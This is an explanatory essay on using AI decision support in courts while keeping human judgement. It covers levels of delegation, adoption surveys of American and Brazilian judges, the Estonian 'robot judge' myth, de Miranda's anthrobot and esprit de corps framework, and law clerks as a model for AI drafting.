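# Judicial Automation: How Courts Can Use AI Decision Support and Keep Human Judgement

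## What judges do and what AI tools in courts do

Judicial automation is the use of software to do work that judges and court staff would otherwise do. Courts have kept their registers and calendars on computers for decades. Newer software searches case law, summarizes long files, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and drafts rulings. Nearly all of it is decision support, which means that a judge considers the software's output before deciding, and the output itself is not binding. Judging involves several kinds of work, and how much of it such software can take over varies from one kind to another.

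### The parts of a decision

Adjudication means deciding a dispute by finding the facts, applying the law to them and giving reasons. In an invented case, a tenant leaves a flat after three years and asks for her $1,500 deposit back. The landlord returns $600 and keeps $900, the price of replacing a stained bedroom carpet. The law lets him deduct the cost of damage "beyond fair wear and tear". She says the stain was there when she moved in, he denies it, and she sues for the $900.

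The judge has to find the facts, above all whether the stain was there on the first day, which may depend on a dated photograph or on which of two people is more believable. The judge also has to interpret the law by settling what "fair wear and tear" covers, and then apply it by deciding whether this stain on this carpet, after three years of ordinary living, is damage that the landlord may charge for. The judge has discretion where the law allows a range of answers, for instance in how much to allow for the carpet already being five years old. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the losing side knows why it lost and an appeal court can check the reasoning. In practice these tasks overlap, because a judge's idea of wear and tear affects what the judge notices in the photographs.

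Some disputes require far less interpretation than others. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference in 1958 with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear from the word "vehicle" whether it also covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the settled uses of a word its core and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A judge can apply the rule as it stands in a clear case, where the facts fall within the core, but in a hard case, where they fall in the penumbra, the judge must look beyond the wording to choose a reading, for example to the purpose of the rule.

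Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who answered Hart the same year, doubted that words alone can identify even the clear cases. He imagined local people who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe seems to have little to do with a monument. This example complicates plans to automate only the clear cases, because somebody has to separate them from the hard ones first, and a case can look clear until a party asks what the rule is for.

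### Three kinds of tool

A rule-based program applies legal rules that people have written in advance, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". For deposits, a lawyer and a programmer might write that if the tenancy has ended, 30 days have passed, and the landlord has sent no list of deductions, then the landlord owes the whole deposit. Someone enters the facts, the program checks the conditions, and the same entries always give the same result. Anyone who can read the rules can trace how the program reached that result. But if the people who wrote the rules misread the statute, or the legislature has since amended it, the program repeats the mistake in every case. The program also can't apply a condition such as "damage beyond fair wear and tear" until a person decides whether it holds, so whoever enters the facts still has to decide the hard part of the case.

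A risk-assessment tool estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Its developers use the records of past defendants to fit a formula that links features such as age and earlier arrests to what those defendants did later. In one common design, the program multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results as *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and converts the sum into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A defendant for whom *z* is −1 gets a probability of about 0.27. If the formula is accurate, about 27 of every 100 people with that score reoffend, but the court cannot tell from the score whether a particular defendant will. The records may also mislead, because they often count arrests, and police do not arrest people evenly across neighbourhoods. An analysis cited in CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* found that COMPAS,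 a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, flagged Black people as likely to reoffend after release more often than white people with similar records.

A large language model (LLM) is a system that produces text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in a very large body of writing and adjusts its internal weights to improve its predictions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. To answer a question, the model generates one likely fragment after another. This process does not itself check the answer against the facts, so a fluent paragraph may cite a case that no court decided. Legal research companies reduce this risk by retrieving real cases and statutes from a database and giving them to the model with the question. The citations then mostly lead to real documents, though the model can still misstate what a court held.

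*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of these errors from American federal judges. One judge's law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version. Of the 11 cases the tool cited, 10 were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified. Specialised legal tools make mistakes too. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports a 2024 Stanford University finding that the legal tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries, although they did better than general chatbots. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then. The Stanford figures are too old to serve as an error rate for the tools on sale now, but they show that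 connecting the earlier tools to a legal database did not make them safe to use unchecked.

### Five levels of delegation

The level of delegation is how much of the work the machine does. A court can handle the same deposit claim at any of five levels.

| Level | What the software does with the claim | What the judge still does |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical tasks | Registers the claim, calculates the fee and the deadline for a reply, transcribes the hearing | Every part of the decision |
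| Finding information | Retrieves the deposit statute and earlier rulings on stained carpets | Reads them, decides which ones govern, looks for what is missing, and does all the work on the facts |
| Summarising and analysing | Turns 140 text messages, two inventories and the photographs into a timeline with a list of disputed points | Checks the timeline against the file, decides whom to believe, interprets and applies "fair wear and tear" |
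| Recommending or drafting | Proposes that the landlord repay $450, because the carpet was halfway through a ten-year life, and writes a judgment to match | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and answers for the reasons |
| Deciding | Orders the landlord to pay $450 and sends the order to both sides | Nothing, unless a party can and does appeal to a human judge |

Even an error at the clerical level can affect the outcome, such as a transcript that turns "the stain wasn't there" into "the stain was there". That kind of error is at least easy to correct once somebody notices it. Summaries are riskier than their place in the middle of the table suggests. Suppose the landlord's agent sent the tenant a message in the first week of the tenancy, apologising for the mark in the bedroom. If the timeline omits that message, a judge who reads only the timeline will get the facts wrong, even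 if they then apply the law correctly. For this sort of reason, one respondent to the survey by Jaitley and colleagues held that nothing can replace reading what the litigants have submitted.

Judges can have AI draft a ruling before or after they decide the case, and the risks differ. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, told Wu that in areas of law he knows especially well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided the case, so he can check the draft against his own decision. A judge who receives the draft first starts from the AI's answer, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026) describes three Brazilian judges. One runs a general prompt on repetitive cases, one decides first and then has a draft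 made, and one has staff avoid AI.

The difficulty of a case also does not determine how much of the decision is delegated to software. If the landlord had simply missed the 30-day deadline, a short rule-based program could decide the claim outright, and a judge would probably reach the same result. When the parties dispute the stain, even a recommendation from the software depends on a judgement about whom to believe.

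### How far use has gone

The best figures for the United States come from the same survey, which a team led from Northwestern University ran in December 2025 and published in spring 2026. Jaitley and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 from a list of 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, taking the same share of each group, and 112 (22.3%) replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. About 22% used one weekly or daily, and 38% had never used any.

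A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way on a question that splits judges evenly. That margin covers only random sampling error. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have preferred not to, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which effect was stronger. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts.

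The 60% figure also overstates regular use, because it includes judges who use a tool "rarely". When asked about tasks rather than tools, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using a listed tool. The tasks that judges named were mostly at the middle levels of delegation, with 30% using AI for legal research and 15.5% using it to review documents. Only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Another 4.5% ticked "inform decisions", and 1.8% ticked "make decisions". That last figure represents two judges, and the questionnaire didn't explain the option, so it is unclear what they meant by it.

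Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with 39.8% saying that others in their chambers use AI for research. The true figure may be higher, because several judges did not know what their staff did with AI. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use, and a fifth formally prohibited it in chambers.

Most American judges sit in state courts, which the Northwestern team did not survey. Attempts to measure AI use in those courts have had little success. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a San Diego judge told a conference about a survey of 135 judges in her county. Only 10 to 12%, or about fifteen people, responded. Most of the judges did not want to discuss their use of AI, and several who had tried it stopped using it after the tools produced inaccurate information.

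In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting a tool from Learned Hand, a start-up that combines LLMs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what it calls an AI clerk. According to CalMatters, the contract is worth roughly $314,000, and six judges and their research attorneys use the tool to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that a California judge may issue before the hearing. Wu reports that the pilot will last a year and for now covers only certain civil motions. Riverside County's court is paying $10,000 for its trial of the tool. Seven attorneys there have access, mainly to write research memos, and the court does not use it for tentative rulings.

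It is less certain how close the Los Angeles pilot comes to real decisions. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, not live cases. However, the contract permits tests on live cases and includes a plan to try the tool in criminal, family and probate work. It names motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction, where a person's liberty may be at stake. The court has promised quarterly evaluations but has not given detailed criteria for expansion, and Learned Hand has not published the results of its own tests for accuracy and bias. Until one of them publishes results, the pilot is evidence that a large court wants such a tool, but it provides little evidence of how well the tool works.

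Brazil offers the closest comparison abroad, and its judges seem to have gone further. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, surveyed 1,041 judges. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that 84% use AI at work, compared with 13.3% in 2024. Of the users, 67.3% draft with it and 66.1% summarise case files. Drafting is thus the most common of these uses in Brazil, while few American federal judges admit to it, though the Brazilian figure may include texts other than rulings. Only 5.5% of the judges systematically disclose their use of AI.

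The rise may be less steep than it looks. Justen (2026) cites a 2024 CNJ report in which about half of judges and court staff already had some experience with generative AI. The 13.3% may therefore measure something narrower, such as regular use at work, and Motta gives no response rate for the new survey. There is stronger evidence that use is now widespread, because surveys of institutions also show it. Meia Hora's *IA está presente em 6 de cada 10 órgãos públicos* (2026) reports an official survey in which 94% of judicial bodies used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of bodies in the executive branch. By a narrower measure, 33 courts, or 64.7% of those that answered, had their own AI project in operation, according to the CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). The CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 82 generative projects, which produce text such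 as summaries and drafts, and 57 predictive ones.

The number of cases probably explains much of this. Justen thinks Brazilian courts probably turned to AI at least partly to cope with an enormous backlog. Roberto Corcioli, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf that he agreed to move to a civil court only because he was willing to use AI on its huge, repetitive caseload. He insists that he and his staff check all the work he delegates to it.

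### The robot judge that Estonia did not build

Many people believe that Estonia has already reached the last level. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for a backlog of small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the system would decide disputes worth less than €7,000, and the parties could appeal to a human judge.

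The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article misleading and said the public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition. *Robot judge*, a later note from the Estonian law firm Ellex, also says that no AI judges are in use in the country.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice did plan to automate the order for payment, a simplified procedure for money claims that leads to an enforceable order if the debtor does not object. A single department of one courthouse handles these claims, which make up around half of all civil cases in Estonia. Court officials run the procedure with software that already generates and sends the documents. The ministry also had two machine-learning projects under way, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove names from published decisions, and it wanted to automate procedural decisions "where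 possible".

A machine that issues an uncontested order for payment has not adjudicated anything in the sense used here, because there is no dispute. Deciding the stained carpet case would be adjudication, although a headline about a robot judge could describe either. The question for courts is which of a judge's tasks they may hand over to software, and on what terms. The terms may matter as much as the task. For example, a machine-written judgment on the carpet is easier to defend if the judge read the file and decided the case before the software drafted it than if the judge read the draft and signed it.

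## The court as a group of people and machines

In *Courts as Anthrobots* (2024), the legal scholar Katalin Kelemen and the philosopher Luis de Miranda treat the people in a court proceeding and the software they use as one group. They argue that anyone automating a court's procedures, for example with a drafting tool, should fit the software, up to a point, to that group's legal tradition or ethos, meaning its settled values and ways of working. This is a philosophical framework, so its value depends on whether its concepts and reasoning are sound. The concepts come from de Miranda's earlier work on group loyalty and robots, which he once explained with a story about a Japanese factory.

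### Anthrobots and esprit de corps

The roboticist Mark Rosheim coined the word "anthrobot" for machines such as robotic arms and exoskeletons. De Miranda gave it a much wider sense in 2016, as he told a conference in Vienna in 2018 in *The Creal in the Time of Artificial Intelligence and Robots*. The "Creal" is his name for a creative flow that he places beneath reality, but his argument about factories does not depend on it. Drawing on Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, he argues that when people organise themselves, they develop procedures and protocols that make part of what each member does automatic. In *Unity between human and social machines*, published by Robohub, he calls human institutions "a form of collective robot".

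A court was an anthrobot by that standard long before it had a computer. A filing deadline expires at the same hour for everyone, and a judge may open every judgment with the same standard wording without thinking about it. When a court adopts new software, it adds it to a group that already works partly by routine.

In *We, Anthrobot* (2016), De Miranda, Rovatsos and Ramamoorthy built a research programme on this idea. They complain that work on robots too often focuses on one person facing one machine, and prefer to start from organised collectives in which people and machines are already entangled. An anthrobotic system is a group of people and machines treated as one organised whole.

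Starting from the whole chambers helps people who write court policy because it prompts them to consider how clerks use AI. A policy written for the judge alone would miss a law clerk who pastes much of the case file into a chatbot before the judge has opened it.

Such a group is held together by its esprit de corps, the shared ethos and loyalty of its members. *Big data, small concepts* (de Miranda and Chabal, 2019) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines it as the members' regard for the honour and interests of the body and for one another as belonging to it. In his Vienna talk, de Miranda put more weight on persistence, describing esprit de corps as a group's capacity to stay united around a common goal and keep its ethos over time. Ethos and loyalty do not always occur together, though. The judges of a court may all write in the same house style but feel no particular loyalty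 to one another.

De Miranda and his two co-authors also propose drawing principles for designing more varied anthrobots from four types of organised group, which they call conformative, autonomist, creative and universalistic. Their abstract doesn't define these terms. Read in their ordinary sense, a conformative group holds together by doing things the same way, and a universalistic one puts standards that apply to everybody above its own customs. "Autonomist" could describe a group that leaves each member free or one that guards its own freedom from outsiders, and courts care about both kinds of independence. Crealectics' *Fabulation and esprit de corps as worldforming in Bergson* (2017), an essay on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, may help explain "creative". It contrasts groups that cohere by opposing outsiders with a rarer and more creative kind that rests on love and openness.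 These are interpretations, and what follows does not rely heavily on them.

The carpet claim can illustrate these types, although the example is not from the paper. In a conformative court, a drafting tool might warn the judge that her draft departs from the wording her colleagues use in deposit claims. In an autonomist court, it might lay out the statute, the inventories and the photographs and leave the outcome blank. Judges in a creative court might want to see two rival readings of "fair wear and tear" side by side. Those in a universalistic court might want the tool to check that the draft answers every argument the tenant made.

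In the Daily Philosophy interview *Luis de Miranda on Esprit de Corps*, de Miranda adds that a group can pass through the four types as stages. This makes the designer's job harder because a tool that fits a court's present stage may keep it there. A court may also need several types in the same week. Uniformity suits a case where a landlord missed the 30-day deadline much better than it suits a dispute over who is lying about a stain.

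### The Shizuoka factory

De Miranda's factory example comes from Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988), which took the story from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei Sangyo*. Star Micronics ran a plant in Shizuoka Prefecture where robotised machining centres worked unattended through the night. The older workers were very proud of this. Several of the younger ones, who programmed and operated the machinery by day, complained that they "felt like robots", and one parent complained that all his son did was push a button. The older workers had helped the engineers design the system and knew what would happen when they pressed a given button, but the system was a black box to the new employees.

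De Miranda describes the older workers and the machines as a system of "well-belonging", and the younger workers and the same machines as a system of isolation. He draws four conditions from this difference. The last column of the table, which is not part of his account, applies them to a court.

| Condition | Older workers | Younger workers | A court with a new drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-design | Designed the system with the engineers | Arrived when it was already running | Judges and staff help settle what the tool drafts, from which documents, and at what point in the case |
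| A stake in success | Had a vested interest in the system | Had a button to push | Judges and staff gain something they value, such as more time to read files |
| Understanding | Knew what each button did | Worked with a black box | Judges and staff know what goes into a draft and where drafts tend to go wrong |
| Attachment | Took pride in it | Felt like robots | Judges and staff regard the tool as part of their own craft |

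De Miranda says that when all four are high, the workers have a good esprit de corps, meaning an attachment to the system that expands their agency, common sense and self-respect.

This evidence is thin. It is a newspaper story about one factory, retold in a book and then in a talk. The older workers had all four conditions and the younger ones apparently had none, so the case can't show which conditions mattered. The groups also differed in age and seniority, and senior workers may be happier at work for reasons unrelated to robots. Attachment is a strange condition for well-belonging, since feeling proud of the system is a large part of what well-belonging means. The story is also about how the workers felt, and nobody reports that the young men made worse parts. In a court, the quality of the decisions is most of what matters, because a judge's contentment does little for a tenant who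 wrongly loses $900.

The four conditions are still a useful checklist for a court's software, provided each is adapted somewhat from the factory to the courtroom.

Co-design transfers best from the factory to the court. If the judges don't decide whether the draft comes before or after their own decision, the supplier will decide through the default settings. But De Miranda remarks that it took only one generation to destroy the well-belonging at the Shizuoka factory, and he suspects that nobody ever meant the co-design to last. If the Los Angeles court later gives Learned Hand's tool to judges outside the pilot, they will be in roughly the same position as the factory's younger workers. To avoid this, a court would have to reopen the design at intervals and let people who had no part in the first version change it.

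A stake in success is a more awkward condition to apply to courts. A machinist who wants the plant to do well wants to make sound parts, which the customer wants too. A judge's incentives depend on how the court defines success. If the court administration counts closed cases, a judge has a stake in signing drafts quickly. A judge who helped to build the tool, and whose name is on the press release, also has a stake in its reputation, and may not be the right person to hear a complaint that it left the landlord's apology out of the timeline. Courts normally keep people with an interest in the outcome away from the decision. The condition should be narrowed so that judges and staff gain from correct decisions and somebody outside the design team hears challenges to the tool.

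De Miranda's condition of understanding is that workers *believe* they understand more or less how the system works. That belief may be enough for well-being, but not for a judge, who is better off knowing that she doesn't understand a program than wrongly supposing that she does. She also lacks the reliable link between a button and its effect that the older workers had, because an LLM may produce different drafts from the same request. What she can know about the tool mostly helps her recognise when to distrust it: which documents it received, what instructions the court gave it, how it did on old cases where the right answer is known, and which page of the file supports each sentence of the draft.

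Some judges may never feel attached to their software. Smith, in *Judgment Day coming for AI algorithms, as shown by two recent reports*, describes a 2025 study of twelve British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court, and takes it as support for the view that the ideal judge remains human. Twelve judges are too few to represent a whole judiciary, but a plan that depends on judges becoming attached to their software is fragile. It may also be unwise, since a judge who is fond of a tool has one more reason not to check it. De Miranda could answer this second objection with his own definition, which counts attachment as good only if it expands a person's agency and common sense. A judge who signs whatever appears on the screen has less of both.

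### From the group to the tool

Set out in steps, the argument for fitting automation to a legal tradition runs like this:

1. Partial automation of a court always brings people and machines together in one system.
2. The people in that system form a group with an ethos.
3. A tool whose designers ignored that ethos will serve the group badly.
4. So designers should fit court automation, to some extent, to the legal tradition or group ethos in which people will use it.

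Kelemen and de Miranda state the beginning and the conclusion of this argument almost outright in their abstract. They leave the claim about ill-fitting tools implicit, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Two invented courts show why the conclusion is attractive. In the first, judges join the bench soon after their legal studies and rise by promotion. They sit in panels of three, work mostly from a written file and issue reasoned judgments in an impersonal house style, with one judge preparing the draft. A tool that reads the file and proposes a judgment in that style has an obvious place here. In the second court, twelve people with no legal training listen to witnesses, talk in private and return a verdict of one or two words, so there is no judgment for the tool to draft. It might help the judge put her instructions to the jury into plainer English, which would be valuable.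 But if it gave the jurors a summary of the testimony, it would interfere with their job of listening to the witnesses themselves.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for words like "ethos", because the two courts follow different procedures. Anyone can learn from the procedural code that juries don't write judgments, and software designers call learning such facts "gathering requirements".

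The concept becomes useful when courts follow the same code but have different habits. Suppose two panel courts operate under one statute. In court A, each of the three judges reads the file and writes a short note before they meet. In court B, the judge who prepares the case circulates a draft and the other two usually sign it. The same drafting tool complies with the law in both courts. In court A it saves some typing, and two judges still come to the meeting with their own views. In court B only one judge was reading the file closely, and a ready-made draft may mean that nobody does. A designer could not learn this from the procedural code and would have to spend time in each court to find out.

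The case for studying the group is strong, but the case for fitting the tool to it is weaker, and the Shizuoka story adds little to the second. Both sets of workers had the same machines in the same factory, but one came to them as designers and the other as operators who arrived later. The story therefore supports co-design much more than it supports matching software to a tradition. If anything, it suggests that a court could do well with a standard product, as long as its judges and staff had a real say in how to use it.

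Fitting a tool to a court's ethos also assumes that the ethos is stable. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, discusses the worry of the American scholars Re and Solow-Niederman that algorithmic systems reinforce "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures to a set of facts. They acknowledge that codified justice is older than AI and point to the federal sentencing guidelines and the grids that officials use for disability benefits. If they are right, a tool that fits a court well at first will slowly push the court towards routine. Kelemen and de Miranda could reply that this makes it more important to know the ethos beforehand, since nobody can notice a change without a record of the starting point. That seems correct, and it also means that the fit has to be checked again later and that a court may sometimes want a tool that counteracts its habits.

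### Whose group, and whose ethos

Partial automation joins people and machines more or less by definition. Whether the people share an ethos is an empirical question, and there is some evidence that they do. In *The World in a Court*, Grisel studies the International Court of Justice from the inside and traces how its organisational practices shape what individuals there do. But the judges of that court come from many legal systems, so any ethos they share belongs to the institution rather than to a single legal tradition. Kelemen and de Miranda write of "the legal tradition or group ethos" as if a designer could use either, but the two will sometimes lead to different tools. The three Brazilian judges in the previous section work under one national tradition and still handle AI in three different ways.

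De Miranda is wary of talk about united groups. In *Why I Call it Ensemblance, rather than Assemblage (Deleuze) or Assembly (Butler)* (Crealectics, 2019), he describes claims of total unity as often ideological and ties them to manipulation, groupthink and social control. "Ensemblance" is his word for a mere semblance of togetherness. *L'esprit de corps* (Hervet and Lantoine, 2025) introduces a journal issue on esprit de corps, a concept that seems elusive and even magical but has powerful effects on how people identify with a group. It would be hard to write esprit de corps into a software contract. When a court president tells a supplier what "our tradition" requires, the supplier is hearing one person's account of it, and the clerks might give a different one.

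Kelemen and de Miranda count "judges, jurors, and other parties involved in court proceedings" among the humans who interact with the machines. That presumably includes a tenant and a landlord, but it doesn't make them part of the *corps*. In *‘Esprit de Corps’ and the French Revolutionary Crisis*, de Miranda explains the French word as an organised group with its own cohesion and interests. The tenant has no such bond with the judge, still less with the landlord, and she will leave after one case. If a designer fits the tool to the ethos of the people who work in the court, she has to deal with a system built around other people's habits. For example, judges who like short judgments full of statutory references could be delighted with a tool that produces them, but the tenant might reread hers and still not know why she lost.

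The best reply to this objection is that serving the parties is, or ought to be, part of a court's ethos. A factory can have a fine team spirit and be indifferent to its customers, but judges who don't care whether they have heard both sides are failing at their own profession. On this view, a tool that pleases the judges but serves the tenant badly is a bad fit by the court's own standards. A court can also act on this idea by involving tenants' advisers, small landlords and lawyers in the design, because they would notice the unreadable judgment well before a real litigant did. The reply answers the objection only where judges hold such an ethos.

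### When loyalty is the problem

Suspicion of esprit de corps is about as old as the phrase. De Miranda and Chabal quote the first academic paper on it, from 1899, whose author called it a "collective egoism" that disdains the individual. De Miranda accepts much of this criticism, and told his Vienna audience that esprit de corps can degenerate into groupthink, sectarianism or bureaucracy. In *Esprit de Corps and the Right (Not) To Belong* (Edinburgh University Press, 2020), he describes a "group narcissism" whose victims are so taken with their group's habits that they behave as if the rest of the world did not exist.

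A drafting tool could make this worse. Suppose a court has its supplier tune the tool on the court's own past judgments, which is the natural way to adapt it. Every judge, including one who joined last month, then starts from a text that resembles what the court has always written. A judge who disagrees with the court's usual view has to replace a fluent draft with her own, perhaps with forty other files waiting. If her colleagues helped build the tool, her disagreement may also look like disloyalty.

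Against this, de Miranda cites Durkheim and Tocqueville, who thought that people become individuals partly by belonging to a group that keeps stimulating them. In a healthy group, he says, experienced members help newcomers. A court that already values argument could make its tool encourage argument too, by having it retrieve dissenting opinions along with the majority's or show a new judge where senior judges have disagreed. De Miranda also insists on a right not to belong, which in a court could become a judge's right to work without the tool and without explaining why.

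Courts have a further protection that the factory lacked. De Miranda and Chabal discuss an 1839 speech in which Emmanuel de la Harpe, a Swiss official, warned that any corporation in charge of a single subject will try to take exclusive possession of it. They read him as calling for counter-powers, and a trial court has several. Its hearings are usually public, opposing lawyers look for its mistakes, and an appeal court can overturn it. These are good reasons to expect less groupthink from a court than from de la Harpe's example, a closed order of priests. The protection weakens if everyone uses the same software. If the appeal judge and both lawyers rely on summaries from the tool the trial judge used, they may all miss the same message from the landlord's agent.

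A group whose ethos was bad from the start is a harder case for the argument than groupthink, in which a good ethos goes wrong. Zoltán Fleck, a Hungarian sociologist of law, argues that subordination marks the ethos of Hungary's judges. Whether or not he is right, a tool suited to a subordinate judiciary would predict which outcome the judge's superiors prefer, put that outcome in the draft and log every departure for the court president to read. The judges might welcome the tool because it would spare them anxious guesswork. All four of the Shizuoka conditions could be high: the judges could have helped to design the tool, have careers that depend on it, know exactly what it does and be grateful for it.

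Kelemen and de Miranda have two replies to this. The easier one relies on the word "understanding" in their abstract, which asks for design with an understanding of the group. A designer can understand subordination in order to work against it. Knowing that these judges fear their superiors, she would make sure that the tool keeps no record of rejected drafts, or at least none that a court president can open. But Kelemen and de Miranda also want automation "optimized for" the tradition or ethos, and a tool that frustrates the habits that define a group is not optimised for that group.

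The better reply draws on de Miranda's distinction in Daily Philosophy between an ethos, which is a subconscious collective attachment, and an *eidos*, which is an explicit and critical allegiance to a set of core values. A group can turn the first into the second. For courts, this would mean fitting the tool to the values that judges would endorse after open argument, rather than those they have merely absorbed. Few judges would publicly defend obedience to the court president as a core value of adjudication, while independence and a fair hearing would be much easier to defend.

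This saves the proposal, but the designer now needs a standard for sorting good habits from bad ones. She can't take that standard from the ethos, because the ethos is what she is sorting. In practice she will take it from a constitution, from the law on judicial independence, or from what the parties are entitled to, so the group's own way of doing things becomes one consideration among several.

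### Local fit and common standards

Some standards of a fair trial are supposed to hold everywhere, and at first sight they leave little room for tailoring. A person's right to an impartial judge can't depend on whether the local court is conformative or autonomist. In *We, Anthrobot*, de Miranda and his colleagues first criticise a "universalistic and individualistic mind-frame" in how people think about robots, and then list the universalistic group as one of four types. Under human rights law, however, universal standards bind all four types.

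The conflict is smaller in practice than it looks, because common standards usually specify what a party must receive and let each court decide how to provide it. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a jury may convict without giving reasons, as long as the accused can understand the verdict by other means. It found against Belgium because the questions put to the jury were too vague to explain the verdict. A panel of career judges can meet the same requirement by giving written reasons. A tool that helps the panel draft those reasons would be very different from one that helps a judge frame precise questions for a jury, but both could serve the accused's right to understand the verdict.

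Real conflict arises when the standard forbids the local habit itself. Few Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI. Suppose this reflects a settled view among judges that the public has no business knowing how they prepare a ruling. A tool that fitted this view would leave no record of its use in the case file. But if litigants have a right to know, the tool has to leave a record, whatever the judges prefer.

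This helps specify the phrase "to a certain extent", which Kelemen and de Miranda leave open in their abstract. Courts can reasonably follow tradition on the style and length of a draft, who on the panel sees it first, and whether the tool proposes an outcome or only assembles the materials, provided that each choice leaves the parties with everything they are owed, including, for the tenant, an explanation of why she lost her $900.

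## Clerk, expert, colleague or supervisor: human roles as models for the machine

Judges relied on other people's thinking long before they used software. Law clerks draft for them, expert witnesses explain subjects the judges don't know, fellow judges on a panel disagree with them, and in some countries a superior checks their rulings. Each of these relationships is acceptable only under certain conditions. People often describe AI by a human job title, as the company Learned Hand does with its "AI clerk", and a judge who accepts the title may assume that the AI meets the conditions for that role.

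### The law clerk

An American law clerk is typically a recent law graduate who assists one judge for a year or two. The judge chooses her, shows her how the chambers work and can ask her to defend any sentence in a draft. Both are lawyers, so the judge also has the training to notice when the clerk has missed something.

Even so, American lawyers have argued for decades about clerks who write opinions, the documents in which judges explain their decisions. Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, supposedly said that people respected the Court "because we do our own work". Dane's *Law Clerks* (2020) describes this as an ideal that American legal culture still professes, even if it does not live up to it. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) cites a study that put the share of federal judges who delegate drafting as high as 95%. *How Should a Judge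 Be* (2016) calls judges who edit their clerks' drafts "editor judges", as opposed to "writer judges", and defends them by comparing a judge to a chief executive.

Jeffrey Rosenthal and Albert Yoon looked for evidence of the change in the text of the opinions. According to SCOTUSblog's *Legal scholarship highlight*, they measured how much each Supreme Court justice's use of common words such as "the" and "also" varied, on the theory that one writer is more consistent than a changing team of clerks. Recent justices' word use varied significantly more than their predecessors'. The word use of Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two appeals judges known for writing their own opinions, varied less than that of any recent justice. This is good indirect evidence that clerks choose more of the words than they used to, but it cannot show whether they also choose the outcomes.

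The critics worry mostly about the reasoning. William Domnarski, a lawyer, argued in a *New York Times* article quoted in the American Judges Association's *Oh How I Wish I had Law Clerks to Write My Orders* (2012) that opinions take more intellectual rigour when judges write them. Even Chief Justice William Rehnquist, whose clerks wrote the first draft of almost all his opinions, held that a justice must keep control of the explanation as well as the outcome. Suppose the tenant with the stained carpet wins on appeal, either because the landlord missed a deadline or because a stain of that kind counts as fair wear and tear. She gets her $900 either way, but the second ruling would help many other tenants, so if a clerk picks the ground and the judge merely approves it, the clerk has made law.

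Dane asks why nobody makes the same complaint about presidents, who have speechwriters, or members of Congress, who rarely draft their own statutes. He considers two answers. The first is that politicians delegate to people with skills they lack, while a judge and her clerk have the same skill. The second is that a statute carries out a political choice, whereas a judicial opinion is the reasoning that the judge was appointed to do. Dane finds the second contrast too neat, partly because an opinion may only justify or reconstruct reasoning already done. This matters for AI drafting because, if the judge asks for a draft before she has worked out her reasons, the case may receive no reasoning other than the draft's.

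Lat's *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks* describes an investigation of a federal trial judge in Atlanta. Her former clerks said she rarely, if ever, made substantive edits to their civil orders and sometimes told them to file an order within minutes of receiving it. The judge replied that closely reviewing finished drafts was the most efficient way to handle her caseload. The investigating committee was "troubled" by the clerks' account but cleared her of misconduct on this point because it was satisfied by her commitment to become more engaged.

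Another former clerk told Lat he could recall a judge overruling his recommendation on a motion only once in more than three years. This could mean that the judges were not really deciding, or that most of the motions were easy. One of Lat's sources thought 90% of cases "decide themselves". Mitu Gulati, a law professor who has interviewed around 150 federal judges with his co-authors, says it is very hard to establish how much delegation would be right. So telling judges to treat AI "like a clerk" does not give them a clear standard.

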